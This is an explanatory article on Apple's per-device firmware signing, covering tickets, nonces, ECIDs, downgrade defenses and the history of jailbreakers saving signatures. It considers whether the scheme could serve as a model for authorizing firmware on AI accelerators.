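# Apple's per-device firmware signing and its use as a model for authorizing AI chip firmware

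## What per-device firmware signing is for

Per-device firmware signing lets a manufacturer decide which versions of its system software a device may install, by issuing a separate cryptographic approval for each device. Apple introduced it in 2009 and now applies it to iPhones, iPads and Macs. When someone installs or updates the system on an iPhone, the installer sends an Apple server a description of the software and a number that identifies the phone's processor. If Apple still permits that version, the server returns a signature that works only on that processor. If Apple no longer permits it, the installation fails, even though the software is genuine and Apple once distributed it. A chipmaker or a public authority could in principle use the same arrangement to control which firmware can be installed on AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models.

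Firmware, in the narrow sense, is the low-level software that starts a processor, loads the operating system and runs the auxiliary chips. Apple's scheme also covers the operating system, and iPhone users have long called the whole package firmware. The word has that wider sense here.

### Signatures and the boot chain

To sign firmware, the manufacturer first computes its hash, a short number of fixed length that an algorithm derives from the contents of the file. Even a small change to the file gives a different hash, and with a sound algorithm nobody can construct a second file that has the same one. Apple's system used an algorithm called SHA-1 in 2013, which produces a 160-bit hash, according to *Where did my iOS 6 TSS data go?* by Jay Freeman, who writes as saurik. Freeman built Cydia, a software store for jailbroken iPhones (phones whose owners have used a flaw to escape Apple's restrictions).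 He opposes the signing scheme, but his early accounts of it are among the best.

The manufacturer then combines the hash with a private key, a secret number that only the manufacturer holds, to produce a digital signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot make one. If F is the firmware, H the hash function, and sk and pk the private and public keys, the manufacturer computes s = Sign(sk, H(F)) and ships s with F. The device recomputes H(F) and accepts the firmware if Verify(pk, H(F), s) succeeds.

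All of this depends on the device storing the right public key where an attacker cannot replace it. Apple's chips store it in the boot ROM, the first code the processor runs, which is built into the silicon at the factory. According to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*, the boot ROM uses this key to check the signature on iBoot, the program that loads the operating system, and runs iBoot only if the check succeeds. iBoot then checks the kernel, the core of the operating system, before running it. Phones with an A9 or earlier processor have an additional loader between the boot ROM and iBoot. If a check fails, the phone stops in a recovery state, and the owner has to connect it to a computer and reinstall the system. The cellular modem and the Secure Enclave, Apple's separate security processor, perform their own secure boots.

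Engineers call this a boot chain, or chain of trust, because each stage verifies the next. Nothing verifies the first stage, the boot ROM, but Apple's *Glossary* notes that neither Apple nor an attacker can alter it. That protects the public key, but also means that a programming mistake in the boot ROM remains for the life of the chip.

### Why a valid signature is not enough

A signature that Apple made in 2008 still verifies today, because the check depends only on the file, the signature and the public key, and none of these has changed. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in version 4 of some firmware that lets anyone holding the device take control of it, and the manufacturer fixes the flaw in version 5. Version 4 still has a valid signature, so an attacker who gets hold of a device running version 5 can install version 4 and exploit the flaw.

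This is a downgrade, the installation of an older, validly signed version, often one with a known flaw. Apple's *System security overview* presents it as a way for an attacker to steal a user's data by rolling the device back to a system the attacker already knows how to break. Owners may have other reasons to downgrade. Saurik pointed out that they could return to a buggy version, take control of the phone, and then perhaps return to a newer one. He added that a device stuck on the old version may already be a serious enough loss. The manufacturer cannot prevent downgrades by retiring the key that signed the old software, because every later version also needs that key, which is in the boot ROM.

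### Three defenses against downgrades

The usual remedy is a rule that new software must not be older than the software it replaces, which the device enforces by comparing version numbers or dates. A version ratchet puts the rule into hardware, using a counter on the chip that can only go up and that sets the oldest firmware version the chip accepts. Nvidia's AI chips have one. A ratchet needs no network or server, and the manufacturer learns nothing about who installs what. Its main drawback is that nobody can lower the counter again. If version 5 raises the counter and then turns out to corrupt data, neither the owner nor the manufacturer can put version 4 back. A careful manufacturer will therefore raise the counter only for serious flaws, so an attacker can still exploit lesser flaws by downgrading the firmware.

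Most vendors stopped at version checks of this kind. Apple went further, and saurik gave two reasons. First, a version check lets someone keep a device at an old version for a long time, reinstalling it whenever necessary. Second, the owner of a device that has gone unused for years can install any version released since, including one with a convenient flaw, when the manufacturer would want the newest. Both problems arise because the counter rises only when the device installs something newer, so a device that has missed several updates has no record that those versions are unsafe.

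With a revocation list, the manufacturer publishes a signed list of the versions it has withdrawn, by hash or by number, and the device refuses anything on it. The list can be more selective than a counter. If a flaw arrived with version 3, the list can exclude version 3 and still allow version 2. But the device has to receive each new list, store it, and refuse to replace it with an earlier one, which requires a small ratchet on the list itself. An attacker who controls the network connection, or an owner who unplugs the cable, can keep the device on a list from before the version was withdrawn. A revocation list works fairly well against a negligent user, but against an owner who wants the old version it has much the same weakness as the ratchet, because both rely on information that has to reach the device beforehand.

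With online approval, a device accepts a version only if the manufacturer's server approves that installation at the time it happens, so a device with no connection can't get approval. Apple illustrates the benefit with security epochs, numbered periods that advance when Apple wants to retire old software. Under ordinary signing, a computer that has recorded only epoch 1 will accept software from epoch 2, even if the current epoch is 5. A signing server has the current number and can refuse everything from before epoch 5, however long the computer has been switched off.

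An example with five firmware versions, the first four of which have known flaws, shows the difference. A device runs version 2, its ratchet is at 2, and the last revocation list it received names versions 1 and 2. The device checks this list when it installs firmware.

| Defense | Versions the device will install | What has to keep working | Way back from a faulty update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature alone | 1 to 5 | Nothing after release | Any earlier version |
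| Version ratchet | 2 to 5 | A counter that nobody can lower | None below the counter |
| Revocation list | 3 to 5 | Delivery of fresh lists to every device | Any version not on the list |
| Online approval | 5 | A server, and a connection at each installation | Only a version the server still approves |

In every row, the device can also keep its current firmware. Online approval is permission to install, so a phone that runs version 2 will continue to start version 2 until somebody tries to reinstall or update it. The scheme cannot control a device that stays on its current version, which matters a good deal if the owner doesn't want to update.

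### What online approval has to include, and what it costs

If the server signed only the hash of version 5, anyone could copy the signature to any device and keep it for later use. Apple calls this kind of signature "global". It works indefinitely on any Mac with the right settings and does not protect against rollback.

Apple uses the ECID, a 64-bit identifier unique to each Apple chip, to stop an approval for one device from being reused on another. The server includes the ECID in what it signs, creating a personalized signature, and the device checks that the signed ECID matches its own. An attacker therefore cannot take flawed old software that Apple once approved for machine A and install it on machine B. The ECID is not secret and does not need to be, because the protection comes from Apple's signature over it.

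An attacker might also record the server's approval of version 4 while Apple still grants it and play it back to the same device a year later, which security engineers call a replay attack. The standard defense is a nonce, a number meant to be used once. The device picks a fresh nonce for each installation, the server includes it in what it signs, and the device rejects any answer that contains a different number. *iOS Platform Security* (2024), a set of lecture slides from the IAIK research institute at Graz University of Technology, summarizes the present scheme as a signature over the operating system image, the ECID and the nonce. Apple's first version, in 2009, left out the nonce.

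The manufacturer can withdraw a version by ceasing to sign it. The period in which the server approves a version is that version's signing window. Windows may overlap. *BPUTIL(1)*, the manual page for a Mac command that sets boot policy, describes an online check that admits only the latest version. Apple's security guide refers more loosely to versions that Apple is "actively" signing, which could include more than one at a time. A server can also reopen an older version's window after a bad release, which a ratchet does not allow.

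Per-device signing causes several problems for users. Apple's *Secure software updates* confirms that updating any device with an Apple-designed chip always requires a network connection to Apple, even when the software comes from a copy on a local Mac. Installations that need Apple's server therefore fail when it has a fault or an outage. Owners also cannot reverse an update. Saurik, in *Caching Apple's Signature Server*, gave the example of someone who accepts an upgrade that breaks an email account or a to-do list on which a business depends, and then finds that Apple will not allow the previous version. App developers who want to test their products on older systems have the same problem.

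Per-device signing also raises a privacy problem. Paul (2022) objected that the update request carried the ECID over an unencrypted connection, so anyone on the local network, the internet provider or an observer further along could read it. Because the number never changes and updates come several times a quarter, such an observer could follow a device from city to city. Encryption would stop eavesdroppers from reading the number, but Apple would still see it because its server needs it to make the signature.

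Whether online approval justifies these drawbacks depends on whom the manufacturer wants to stop. A well-maintained ratchet provides most of the protection against a thief who has stolen one up-to-date phone. Online approval adds much more against an owner who plans ahead and wants to avoid the latest version.

### Apple's stated aim and the start in 2009

Apple calls its scheme system software authorization. Apple's platform security guide (2026) says the purpose is to check that "only legitimate software from Apple, appropriate to supported devices ...". The guide adds that Apple can stop signing older versions with known vulnerabilities to "help prevent downgrade attacks". In these passages, the adversary is someone attacking the user.

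The people who first noticed the scheme, in 2009, saw themselves as its targets. iPhone OS 2 had signatures but no protection against downgrades, and hackers had broken the boot chain of existing phones so thoroughly that saurik judged only new hardware could repair it. That hardware was the iPhone 3GS, which came with iPhone OS 3. On June 26, iClarified's *GeoHot Says iPhone 3GS Owners Should Do This Now* (2009) passed on a warning from George Hotz, a well-known iPhone hacker. He had found that Apple's servers now generated signatures for each individual phone during a restore (a full reinstallation through iTunes), and he advised owners to collect theirs before a new version came out.

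He was right about the urgency, because by September 15 Apple had released version 3.1 and was refusing to sign 3.0, as iClarified's *Saurik Creates Signature Server for iPhone 3GS Jailbreakers* (2009) reported. This was an early case of Apple closing a signing window, and owners without saved signatures could no longer go back to 3.0. Ordinary users saw only a new message in iTunes, "Verifying restore with Apple...", which TUAW's *Saurik live chat* (2009) called "new, unexpected, and possibly worrying".

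Saurik pointed out, as Apple's documents do not, that the server allowed Apple both to keep modified firmware off the phone and to recall firmware it had already released. The same mechanism protects against thieves, and it cannot distinguish an attacker from the owner, so it restricts both. Restricting the owner is grounds for complaint about the scheme on a phone, but it would be the reason to adopt it for an AI chip whose owner may be the adversary.

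Anyone who designs such a service has to get the following right:

1. Specify what the device sends, what the server signs and what each boot stage checks, so that no component runs without approval.
2. Tie each approval to one chip, without assuming that this will stop the chip's owner from saving the approval for later.
3. Make the device produce a nonce that the owner cannot choose or bring back, so that each approval serves for one installation.
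4. Run the signing server, protect its key, and decide when each signing window closes.
5. Provide for old systems, owners' own software and security research without opening the same door to everyone else.
6. Plan for a flaw in the boot ROM, which no update can repair.
7. Work out which of these measures still hold on an AI accelerator, in the hands of an owner who may want to defeat them.
8. Settle who decides which firmware the server approves, and who can overrule that decision.

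## How one device gets a firmware authorization and checks it

Suppose the owner of an iPhone connects it to a computer and starts a restore. The phone's ECID is 0x00123456789ABCDE. Apple is signing version 5 of the system and has stopped signing version 4. This example follows Apple's actual procedure, using a fictional phone and numbers.

Apple's security guide only outlines that procedure. *Ticket Authorized Secure Installation and Boot* (Hauck and Brouwer, 2012), a patent that Apple filed in December 2008, describes the full sequence. The phones that Apple later shipped may differ in places from the patented design. The description of the message format comes from The iPhone Wiki's *SHSH Protocol*, where jailbreakers documented the traffic between iTunes and Apple's server.

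### One restore from start to finish

1. The phone enters recovery mode and generates a nonce, here a long number beginning 7F3A. It sends the nonce and its ECID to the computer.
2. The computer opens the build manifest, a file in the firmware package that lists every component with its hash. The manifest has separate entries for an update, which keeps the user's data, and for a full erase. The computer picks the entry for this model and this kind of installation, copies the hashes, and adds the ECID and the nonce.
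3. The computer sends this request to the signing server at gs.apple.com as an ordinary web request.
4. The server compares the hashes with those of the versions it permits. Version 5 is among them, so the server puts the hashes, the ECID and the nonce into one document, the ticket, and signs it.
5. The computer passes the ticket to the phone, along with a small temporary system that will carry out the installation. The phone checks Apple's signature, its own ECID and its own nonce. It then hashes each part of the temporary system and starts it only if the hashes match those in the ticket.
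6. The temporary system writes version 5 to the phone's storage and compares the disk image and each boot component with the ticket. If everything matches, it stores the ticket in place of the old one and restarts the phone.

In the patent, the phone sets a flag at the start of step 6 and clears it only at the end of the step. While set, the flag forces the phone back into recovery mode, so an interrupted restore cannot leave a partly installed system that starts normally.

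The phone has to enforce the result, because the owner can replace iTunes on their computer with a program that skips steps 3 and 4. *Downgrading iOS* (iH8sn0w, 2012), a set of slides for a jailbreaking conference, describes how this worked in iOS 5. At the start of a restore, the phone receives a small loader called iBSS over the cable. iBSS does not run any further component until it has a valid ticket for the nonce it just generated.

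The end of the process was less strict in iOS 5, where a restore finished without an error even if the computer supplied no ticket to store. Jailbreakers used this gap to write an old ticket to the phone themselves. In iOS 6, Apple made the restore fail if the ticket was missing. A check like this has to reject a missing authorization just as it rejects an invalid one, which is easy to overlook when every test case includes a ticket.

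Apple changed the order of steps for updates that start from a working phone. *Ticket-based personalization* (Gosnell, Hauck and colleagues, 2013), a later Apple patent, describes a process in which the running system generates the nonce and contacts the server before the phone enters restore mode. After the restart, the first bootloader compares the nonce in the ticket with the one the phone has kept. The patent's reason for the change is that, in the older order, a server fault came to light only when the phone was already in restore mode, and the owner then had to reboot it.

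The request contains no proof that it came from the phone it names. *tsschecker*, an open-source program that reports which versions Apple is signing, fills in a random ECID and nonce if the user supplies none. A stranger gains little by requesting a ticket for someone else's phone, because the ticket works only on that phone. But the phone's owner can request one from any computer at any time, without installing any firmware.

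### What the request and the ticket contain

The server copies most of the request into the ticket. The request uses descriptive keys, while tickets in the current format use four-letter tags.

| Field | Request key and ticket tag | In the example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip type | ApChipID, CHIP | 0x9001 | An approval for one processor model could cover another |
| Board | ApBoardID, BORD | 0x0C | Two products with the same processor could accept each other's firmware |
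| ECID | ApECID, ECID | 0x00123456789ABCDE | One approval would work on every phone of that model |
| Nonce | ApNonce, BNCH | 7F3A... | The owner could save the ticket and install version 5 long after Apple stopped signing it |
| Security domain | ApSecurityDomain, SDOM | 1 | Unclear, because no public source explains the field |
| Component hashes | Digest, DGST | One for each component | The ticket would identify the phone and leave the software open |

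The iPhone Wiki lists the use of the security domain as unknown. Boot code compares it with a value in the chip. It may separate groups of chips whose approvals should not be interchangeable, such as those in Apple's development units and retail phones, but this is a guess based on the name and the check.

The list of hashes also has to be complete, as saurik discovered in 2013. His Cydia software had been requesting tickets for its users, and it left out every file that the older signing format did not need. Apple's server signed these incomplete lists. The resulting tickets for iOS 6.0 to 6.1.2 had valid signatures but could not boot a phone, because some components had no entry. Nobody noticed for months. The phones were never at risk, since a component without an entry does not run, but users would have been saved a good deal of trouble if the server had rejected incomplete lists.

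A request can cover more than the main processor. *tsschecker* has options for a second nonce, which belongs to the Secure Enclave, and for the serial number of the cellular modem, which receives its own ticket. The designers of an accelerator board with several processors would also have to decide which ones need their own authorization, because any processor that loads firmware without a check gives an attacker a way in.

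### What a refusal looks like

If the owner selects version 4 instead, the request has the same form and contains version 4's hashes. The server finds no permitted version that matches, and replies with one line:

```
STATUS=94&MESSAGE=This device isn't eligible for the requested build.
```

For version 5 the reply would begin with STATUS=0 and the message SUCCESS, and would include the ticket.

The refusal message is misleading, because the device hasn't changed since Apple last approved version 4 for it. According to The iPhone Wiki, the server returns the same code when Apple has stopped signing a version, when the version never existed, and when the request includes a property the server won't grant, so an owner can't tell from the message which of these applies.

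Apple does not need to sign the refusal, because someone who controls the network and forges one achieves no more than they would by cutting the connection. A forged approval would be useful to an attacker, but the phone would reject it because it lacks Apple's signature. The security of the scheme therefore does not depend on a private connection to the server.

In the patent's sequence, the phone receives the refusal before it has overwritten anything, so it can restart into the old system if that system still works.

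### From one signature per file to one ticket

The ticket is the second of Apple's two designs. In the first, introduced with the iPhone 3GS in 2009, the server returned a separate personalized signature, called an SHSH blob, for each file. iH8sn0w counted about 17 files that needed one, including the bootloaders, the kernel, the startup logo and the device tree (a file that describes the phone's hardware to the kernel).

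Each signature had to cover both the file and the ECID. The files can total hundreds of megabytes, so Apple used a property of SHA-1 to avoid having the server hash every file again for each phone with that phone's ECID added.

SHA-1 reads a file in 64-byte blocks, using each block to update a 160-bit running value. Anyone who has the running value and the length of the data so far can continue the calculation without seeing the earlier blocks. Apple therefore hashed each file once, without its signature section, stopped before the final step, and put the running value in the build manifest. The manifest entry, which jailbreakers call a partial digest, takes up 28 bytes: 20 for the running value, 4 for the length of the file, and 4 for the block size, which is always 64.

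The computer sent the partial digest to the server, which added the ECID, finished the hash and signed the result. The server never had to handle the file itself. The signature was s = Sign(sk, H(F ∥ ECID)), where sk is the server's signing key, H is the hash function, F is the file and ∥ joins two pieces of data end to end. The computer then replaced the generic signature in each file with the personalized one before sending the file to the phone.

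This design had two weaknesses besides the missing nonce. It required many signatures, about 17 per phone for each new release installed. The signatures also didn't tie the files together. A phone that had received signatures for versions 4 and 5 had two valid kernels and two valid bootloaders, with nothing to specify which kernel belonged with which bootloader, so an attacker might find a combination that Apple had never tested. Hauck and Brouwer listed preventing such mixing as one of their three aims, along with keeping exploitable releases off new devices and off devices already in use.

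A ticket addresses both weaknesses. It lists the hashes of all the components of one release under a single signature. Because the ECID has its own field, the ticket can use hashes of the original files, so partial digests are unnecessary and the computer no longer has to rewrite each file. The iPhone Wiki's *APTicket* describes the first version as a signed set containing the ECID, chip type, board and SHA-1 hashes, followed by the signature and two certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder. These two connect the server's signing key to the Apple key in the boot ROM.

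Saurik estimated that the ticket reduced signing by a factor of 10 to 20. The reduction was smaller on the phones of 2011 because their boot ROMs could check only per-file signatures, so Apple could not drop the old format entirely. By iH8sn0w's count, two of the 17 per-file signatures remained, one for the first loader in a normal start and one for the first loader in a restore. With the ticket, that made three signatures instead of 17, a reduction by a factor of just under six. Saurik's range fits a phone that uses the ticket for everything, where one signature replaces 17.

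The first of those phones was the iPhone 5s, whose A7 processor had a boot ROM that could read tickets. A chipmaker that wants to introduce a better authorization format faces the same constraint, because chips it has already sold will require the old format for their first boot stage for as long as they are in use.

### The Image4 format

The format that came with the A7 is Image4, and Apple still uses it. The most detailed public account comes from a researcher who goes by amarioguy and who reverse-engineered the boot code of the iPhone 16 Pro Max. As amarioguy explained in *An analysis of iBoot’s Image4 parser* (2025), an Image4 file can have three sections:

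- IM4P, the payload, contains the component itself, such as iBoot or the kernel, often in compressed form. It has a short tag for the type of component and a version string.
- IM4M, the manifest, is the ticket. It is the only signed section.
- IM4R, the restore information, contains values that the restore program adds on the owner's computer. Among them is the raw value from which the phone computed its nonce by hashing.

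Apple distributes the payloads without a manifest. The restore program attaches the manifest once the signing server has issued it, and the boot code treats a payload that has none as untrusted. In the older format a file could arrive with Apple's generic signature already inside. With Image4 the firmware that anyone can download is inert until a server has approved it for a particular chip. (Macs are an exception, since their owners can choose a setting that accepts global signatures.)

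The manifest has two kinds of entries. Manifest properties apply to the whole installation and include the chip type, board, ECID, security domain and nonce. Object properties apply to one component and include its hash. This hash links the payload in the unsigned IM4P section to the signed IM4M section, so replacing the payload breaks the match.

*micro-tss 0.1.0*, a small open-source imitation of Apple's server, shows that building a manifest takes little work. The program converts each key in the request to its four-letter tag, adds a few values of its own and signs the result. It has no list of permitted versions and approves whatever the request describes. Real phones reject its tickets because it doesn't have Apple's signing key. For a chipmaker building a signing server, protecting the signing key and deciding what to approve are harder than writing this code.

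The manifest can also restrict what an approved component may do. The request marks each component as "Trusted" or not, and *micro-tss* turns this mark into the EKEY property. amarioguy found that if EKEY is false, the boot code has the processor's built-in encryption keys disabled before the component starts. An authorization can therefore let firmware run while withholding some of the chip's functions, which could be useful on other kinds of hardware.

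Apple guards against its own mistakes with rules in the certificates for its signing keys, which can require a manifest property to be present, absent, or set to a specific value. Apple's security guide gives the example of the ECID, which must be present in a personalized manifest and absent from a global one. If a server fault left the ECID out of a personalized ticket, phones would reject it. Without the rule, the ticket would work on every phone of that model, and Apple could not revoke it. Most of the certificates that amarioguy examined also fix the chip type, so someone who stole one signing key could use it for only one model of processor.

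### What the phone checks each time it starts

The server approves the firmware once, in step 4, while the phone repeats most of its own checks every time it starts. This difference determines whether Apple controls which firmware people install or which firmware they run.

Several independent sources agree that the phone checks the ticket each time it boots. According to Apple's guide, the installer requests an Image4 manifest once, and the boot ROM or the next loader evaluates it at startup. The iPhone Dev Team, a group of jailbreakers, noticed the change in the first test version of iOS 5. MacStories' *Apple Blocks SHSH Blob Method Of Downgrading Firmware Versions In iOS 5* quoted the group's warning in June 2011 that ticket authentication would take place "at every boot, not just at restore time".

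Boot-time checking itself was older. The boot ROM of the iPhone 3GS already checked the personalized signature on the first loader.

In current phones, the boot ROM loads the first component and its manifest from the phone's storage. It follows the certificates back to Apple's key, checks the signature on the manifest, and applies the certificate rules. Then it hashes the payload and compares the hash, the ECID and the other properties with the manifest. If everything matches, it records a hash of the manifest in a hardware register, locks the register and starts the component.

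The next stage hashes the manifest that accompanies its own component. If the hash matches the value in the register, the boot ROM has already verified this manifest, so the code saves time by skipping the certificate and signature checks. It still checks the component's hash. On retail phones, it also rejects any component that comes with a different manifest, even one with a valid signature from Apple. This rule implements the patent's aim of preventing mixtures, and amarioguy found that only Apple's internal staff can obtain a manifest that lifts it. On a Mac, the owner's local security policy can also allow mixing.

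The Secure Enclave has its own boot ROM, which verifies the hash and signature of the Enclave's software. If the check fails, the Enclave stays unusable until the chip resets.

A restore and an ordinary start differ most in how the boot code checks the nonce. During a restore, the components arrive over the cable, and the boot code compares the nonce in the ticket with the number the hardware has just generated. At an ordinary start, the component comes from the phone's own storage, and the boot code hashes the raw value in the IM4R section and compares the result with the nonce in the ticket. Both values date from the same restore, so they still match years later. Apple had little choice, because a phone that required a fresh nonce at every start would need a new ticket from the server each time its owner switched it on.

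| Check | During a restore | At an ordinary start |
|---|---|---|
| Apple currently permits this version | Yes, on the server | No |
| Apple signed the ticket | Yes | Yes, with later stages relying on the boot ROM's check |
| The ticket is for this chip and board | Yes | Yes |
| The nonce matches | Against the phone's current nonce | Against a value stored since the restore |
| The boot components match their hashes | Yes, including the temporary system | Yes |
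| The rest of the operating system matches | Yes, as a disk image | Since iOS 15, through a hash of the system volume |

Apple extended the scheme gradually, as the last row reflects. In the 2008 patent, the phone compares the disk image with the ticket only during the restore, and the startup checks end with the kernel. Since iOS 15, the manifest has also included a hash covering the whole system volume, the part of storage that contains the operating system.

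One of the startup checks does concern the software's age. Manifests contain a security epoch, and Hauck and Brouwer describe a hardware epoch number that the boot ROM can use when it verifies the first loader. This is an ordinary version ratchet, with the usual limits.

Apple therefore approves the software when it is installed. At each start, the phone confirms, without contacting Apple, that its software is what Apple approved for that chip on the day of the restore. Apple describes the strictest Mac setting as requiring software that was "the latest that was available at install time".

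A run license would need a way to expire, but neither the patent's list of ticket fields nor the wiki's description includes an expiry date. If a designer added one, the chip would also need a clock that its owner could not set back. The alternative is to require a fresh nonce at every start, or at intervals while the chip is running, but the machine would then depend on the server for its daily operation.

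## Why binding a signature to the device number did not stop reuse

The signatures that Apple issued for the iPhone 3GS in 2009 contained no nonce. The only device-specific part was the ECID, which stays the same for the life of the chip, so the phone could not check when Apple had made a signature. An owner who obtained a signature for version 4 while Apple still approved that version could keep installing it on that phone indefinitely.

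To check a file F with signature s, the phone computed Verify(pk, H(F ∥ ECID), s). Apple's public key pk and the phone's ECID could not change, and the owner's computer supplied F and s. A file and signature that passed once would therefore pass every time on that phone, whatever Apple's current policy.

A nonce, a random number chosen by the phone for each request, would have prevented this reuse. Saurik observed in September 2009 that Apple's exchange used the ECID where it should have used a random number. He called replaying an old answer a "beginner's attack" that Apple could easily have prevented. In his 2013 account, he wrote that the server sometimes put random data into a blob, apparently "for good measure". Random data from the server does not prevent replay, because the phone did not choose it and has nothing to compare it with.

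The ECID did make downgrades harder, because each phone needed its own signature and somebody had to request it while Apple was still signing that version. A phone still in its box when Apple stopped signing a version would normally have no signature for it.

In June 2009, the iPhone Dev Team held back its jailbreak tool for the iPhone 3GS because publishing it at once would have let Apple fix the flaw it used in every phone not yet shipped. HITB's *iPhone Dev Team delays 3GS jailbreak/unlock* (2009) reported that the group could already jailbreak the 3GS through a flaw in iBoot, but the method required the phone's ECID, which nobody could look up before buying the phone.

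### From one saved signature to full sets

George Hotz urged owners to act immediately, warning that "Apple may change their minds". He had first suggested recording the data passing over the USB cable during a restore, but conceded that this was complicated, so he set up a website, purplera1n.com, to obtain a signature for them. The iPhone FAQ's *iPhone 3GS* reproduces his appeal.

The site gave each owner a small file. According to The iPhone Wiki's *purplera1n*, the file contained the phone's ECID and Apple's signature for one component, the 3.0 version of iBSS, the first loader in a restore. That signature was enough for a jailbreak because this version of iBSS had a flaw. Someone who could load it could take control of the phone at that point and then switch off all the later checks. Old approvals are therefore most dangerous for the flawed component closest to the start of the boot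 chain.

A saved iBSS signature was useless without a program that could exploit it, and according to the wiki, nobody ever wrote one for purplera1n's files. Saurik's approach was instead to save the signatures for all the files, so that iTunes itself could perform an ordinary restore once a server supplied them.

He built that server. With owners' permission, Cydia sent their devices' ECIDs to Apple while Apple was still signing 3.0, and stored all the signatures Apple returned. An owner could later direct iTunes to saurik's server instead of Apple's, and it would return the stored signatures. If it had none stored, it passed the request to Apple and saved the response.

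The phone accepted these answers because they contained genuine Apple signatures and it did not check who had delivered them. Apple could have made iTunes verify the server's identity, but an owner could have replaced iTunes.

The substitution was complete enough to confuse at least one user. A reader commenting on iClarified's *Apple Blocks Saurik's SHSH Servers* (2011) asked why an error page at Apple's signing address gave saurik's email address as the contact, then remembered that he had redirected his own computer.

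Downgrading still caused trouble for phones that had already moved to 3.1. That version had reorganized part of the storage in a way the older iBoot could not read, so the first restore attempt failed. The second also ended in an error, which Saurik believed came from the cellular modem, because it already had its 3.1 firmware and the 3.0 package could not replace it. But the main system did go back to 3.0, and a jailbreak got the phone to start normally. The update caused these problems, not the signature check.

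### Why one person could collect millions of signatures

Cydia began offering to save signatures only shortly before Apple stopped signing 3.0. Many owners missed the deadline, but saurik reported in September 2009 that signatures were on file for over 50,000 iPhone 3GS units. He immediately started collecting signatures for 3.1. Someone had reportedly found another flaw in that version, but no jailbreak for it was available yet.

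Jailbreakers began routinely collecting signatures in advance. Signatures take up almost no space, and nobody can know during a signing window which version will turn out to have a useful flaw, so it made sense to save signatures for every version for every phone. When Apple released a new version, saurik's server requested signatures for every ECID on its list. By his own account, the list eventually held tens of millions. Earlier, a user called thelatinist, who was an outsider, put it at "well over a million" in the MacRumors forum thread *How long for Cydia to upload SHSH for new firmware?*

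The list later included phones that did not need Apple's approval. Starting with iOS 4, iTunes would not finish restoring some older models unless it could get signatures for them. iClarified's *Apple is Now Doing Soft SHSH Blob Checks* (2010) described this as a "soft" check that jailbreaking tools could easily bypass. Cydia began saving signatures for those models anyway.

Collection on this scale was possible because the ECID was not secret and Apple's server required no proof that a request came from the phone it named. iTunes displays the ECID to anyone who connects the phone, according to The iPhone Wiki's *ECID*. In a forum post in *can someone explain something about cydia and sshs blobs*, an iPhone 4 owner called Sherifftruman, whose phone was running version 4.0.1, was puzzled to find that Cydia also held a signature for 4.0.2, which he had never installed.

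Apple could have made signatures harder to collect without stopping owners from reusing them. If each phone had contained a secret key and signed its own requests, Saurik's server could not have requested signatures using only a device number stored in a database. But an owner could still have begun a real restore and saved Apple's response. Limiting the number of requests from one address would have slowed a central collector but not affected an owner who made a single request. Keeping the ECID secret would have done even less to stop owners, who have the phone in their hands. A saved response becomes useless if the phone requires a different one for each restore, and Apple added this requirement in 2011 by including a nonce.

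Whether a central collector or the individual owner saves the approvals matters more for AI chips than it did for phones. A company with 10,000 accelerators can save all 10,000 approvals itself, without an outside archive.

### How collection moved to the owners' devices

Saurik's central server could send requests only so fast, and it had to send them before each window closed. For 10 million ECIDs and a two-week window, it would have to send more than eight requests a second, nonstop. Delays appeared as early as 2009, when users in the forum thread *make my life easier is back in cydia* quoted a message from Cydia: "The TSS queue is deep: check tomorrow."

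Apple's server also had some protection against floods of requests. Release notes published by iClarified show that the developer of TinyUmbrella, a program that saved signatures on the owner's own computer, lengthened the pause between its requests because asking too quickly got the user's internet address temporarily banned. A person saving signatures for a few phones could wait out such a ban, but delays were a much bigger problem for a server working through millions.

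In 2013, Saurik explained why Apple could easily block his servers. The ECIDs on file outnumbered them by hundreds of thousands to one, so it was "very obvious how to shut down such an operation". Apple only had to look for the few addresses requesting signatures for enormous numbers of phones. By then, he had been unable to run the proxy or collect signatures centrally for about two years.

It is less clear whether Apple blocked him. In April 2011, a developer known as chpwn claimed that Apple had cut off all of Amazon's hosting service from its signing server to stop saurik. iClarified published the claim, then corrected it when saurik replied. He said that his proxy had never run on Amazon's EC2 service, and that a mistake in synchronizing his code had kept it from saving new signatures. His later remark that his bulk requests were "too fast for Apple" still suggests that Apple restricted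 him in some way, but he did not say how or when.

Owners' devices could instead make the requests. iClarified's *iSHSHit Downloads Your SHSH Blobs Directly to Your iDevice* (2010) described an early tool that saved signatures on the phone and could email them to the owner. Saurik devised a system called TSS@home, in which phones would fetch small batches of work from his server and request signatures on behalf of other phones. In the simpler version he released, each phone requested only its own signatures and uploaded them to his archive.

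Cydia also began saving signatures automatically. It had originally asked owners to choose an option called "Make my life easier". From version 1.1, it saved whatever signatures were available each time the owner opened it, according to The iPhone Wiki's *Cydia SHSH Server*. iClarified's *Cydia 1.1 Released!* (2011) dates that version to March 26, 2011.

Apple would have found this arrangement much harder to block, because a request for one phone's signatures from that phone's own internet connection looks much like the start of a genuine update. Blocking only the addresses that send many requests would miss it, and a broader block would stop ordinary customers from updating.

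Saurik now could not trust the signatures that strangers uploaded. Someone might deliberately submit damaged or invented ones, and the phone's owner would discover this only when it was too late to request replacements. MuscleNerd, who developed the jailbreaking tool redsn0w, sketched a procedure for checking each upload the way an iPhone does at startup. The check confirmed that a signature was authentic but not that the request behind it had been complete, so the unusable iOS 6 tickets got through.

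### The users' case and Apple's case

Saurik named two groups that wanted to go back to old versions: jailbreakers and App Store developers. A developer may have customers who still run last year's system and report a crash that does not occur on the current one. To reproduce the crash, the developer needs a phone running last year's system, but once Apple stops signing that version, a phone that has been updated cannot go back to it. A company can keep some phones that it never updates, but a failed installation would force any of them onto the current version.

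That last difficulty affected ordinary owners too. When Apple stopped signing a version, it refused to approve reinstalling it as well as downgrading to it. An owner who was content with 3.0 and had to restore the phone after a fault would end up with 3.1. By 2013, saurik considered the main use by far for saved iOS 6 authorizations, on the older phones that could use them, to be helping owners who had updated by accident or damaged the installation and wanted the same version back. In 2009 he had urged owners to register with his server even if they never intended to jailbreak, in case an update broke something they relied on.

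His larger argument was that people who owned a phone should be able to modify it as they could a desktop computer. He complained that Apple kept useful programs such as Google Latitude out of its App Store. He said, without giving a source, that more than 10 percent of iPhone users jailbroke their phones.

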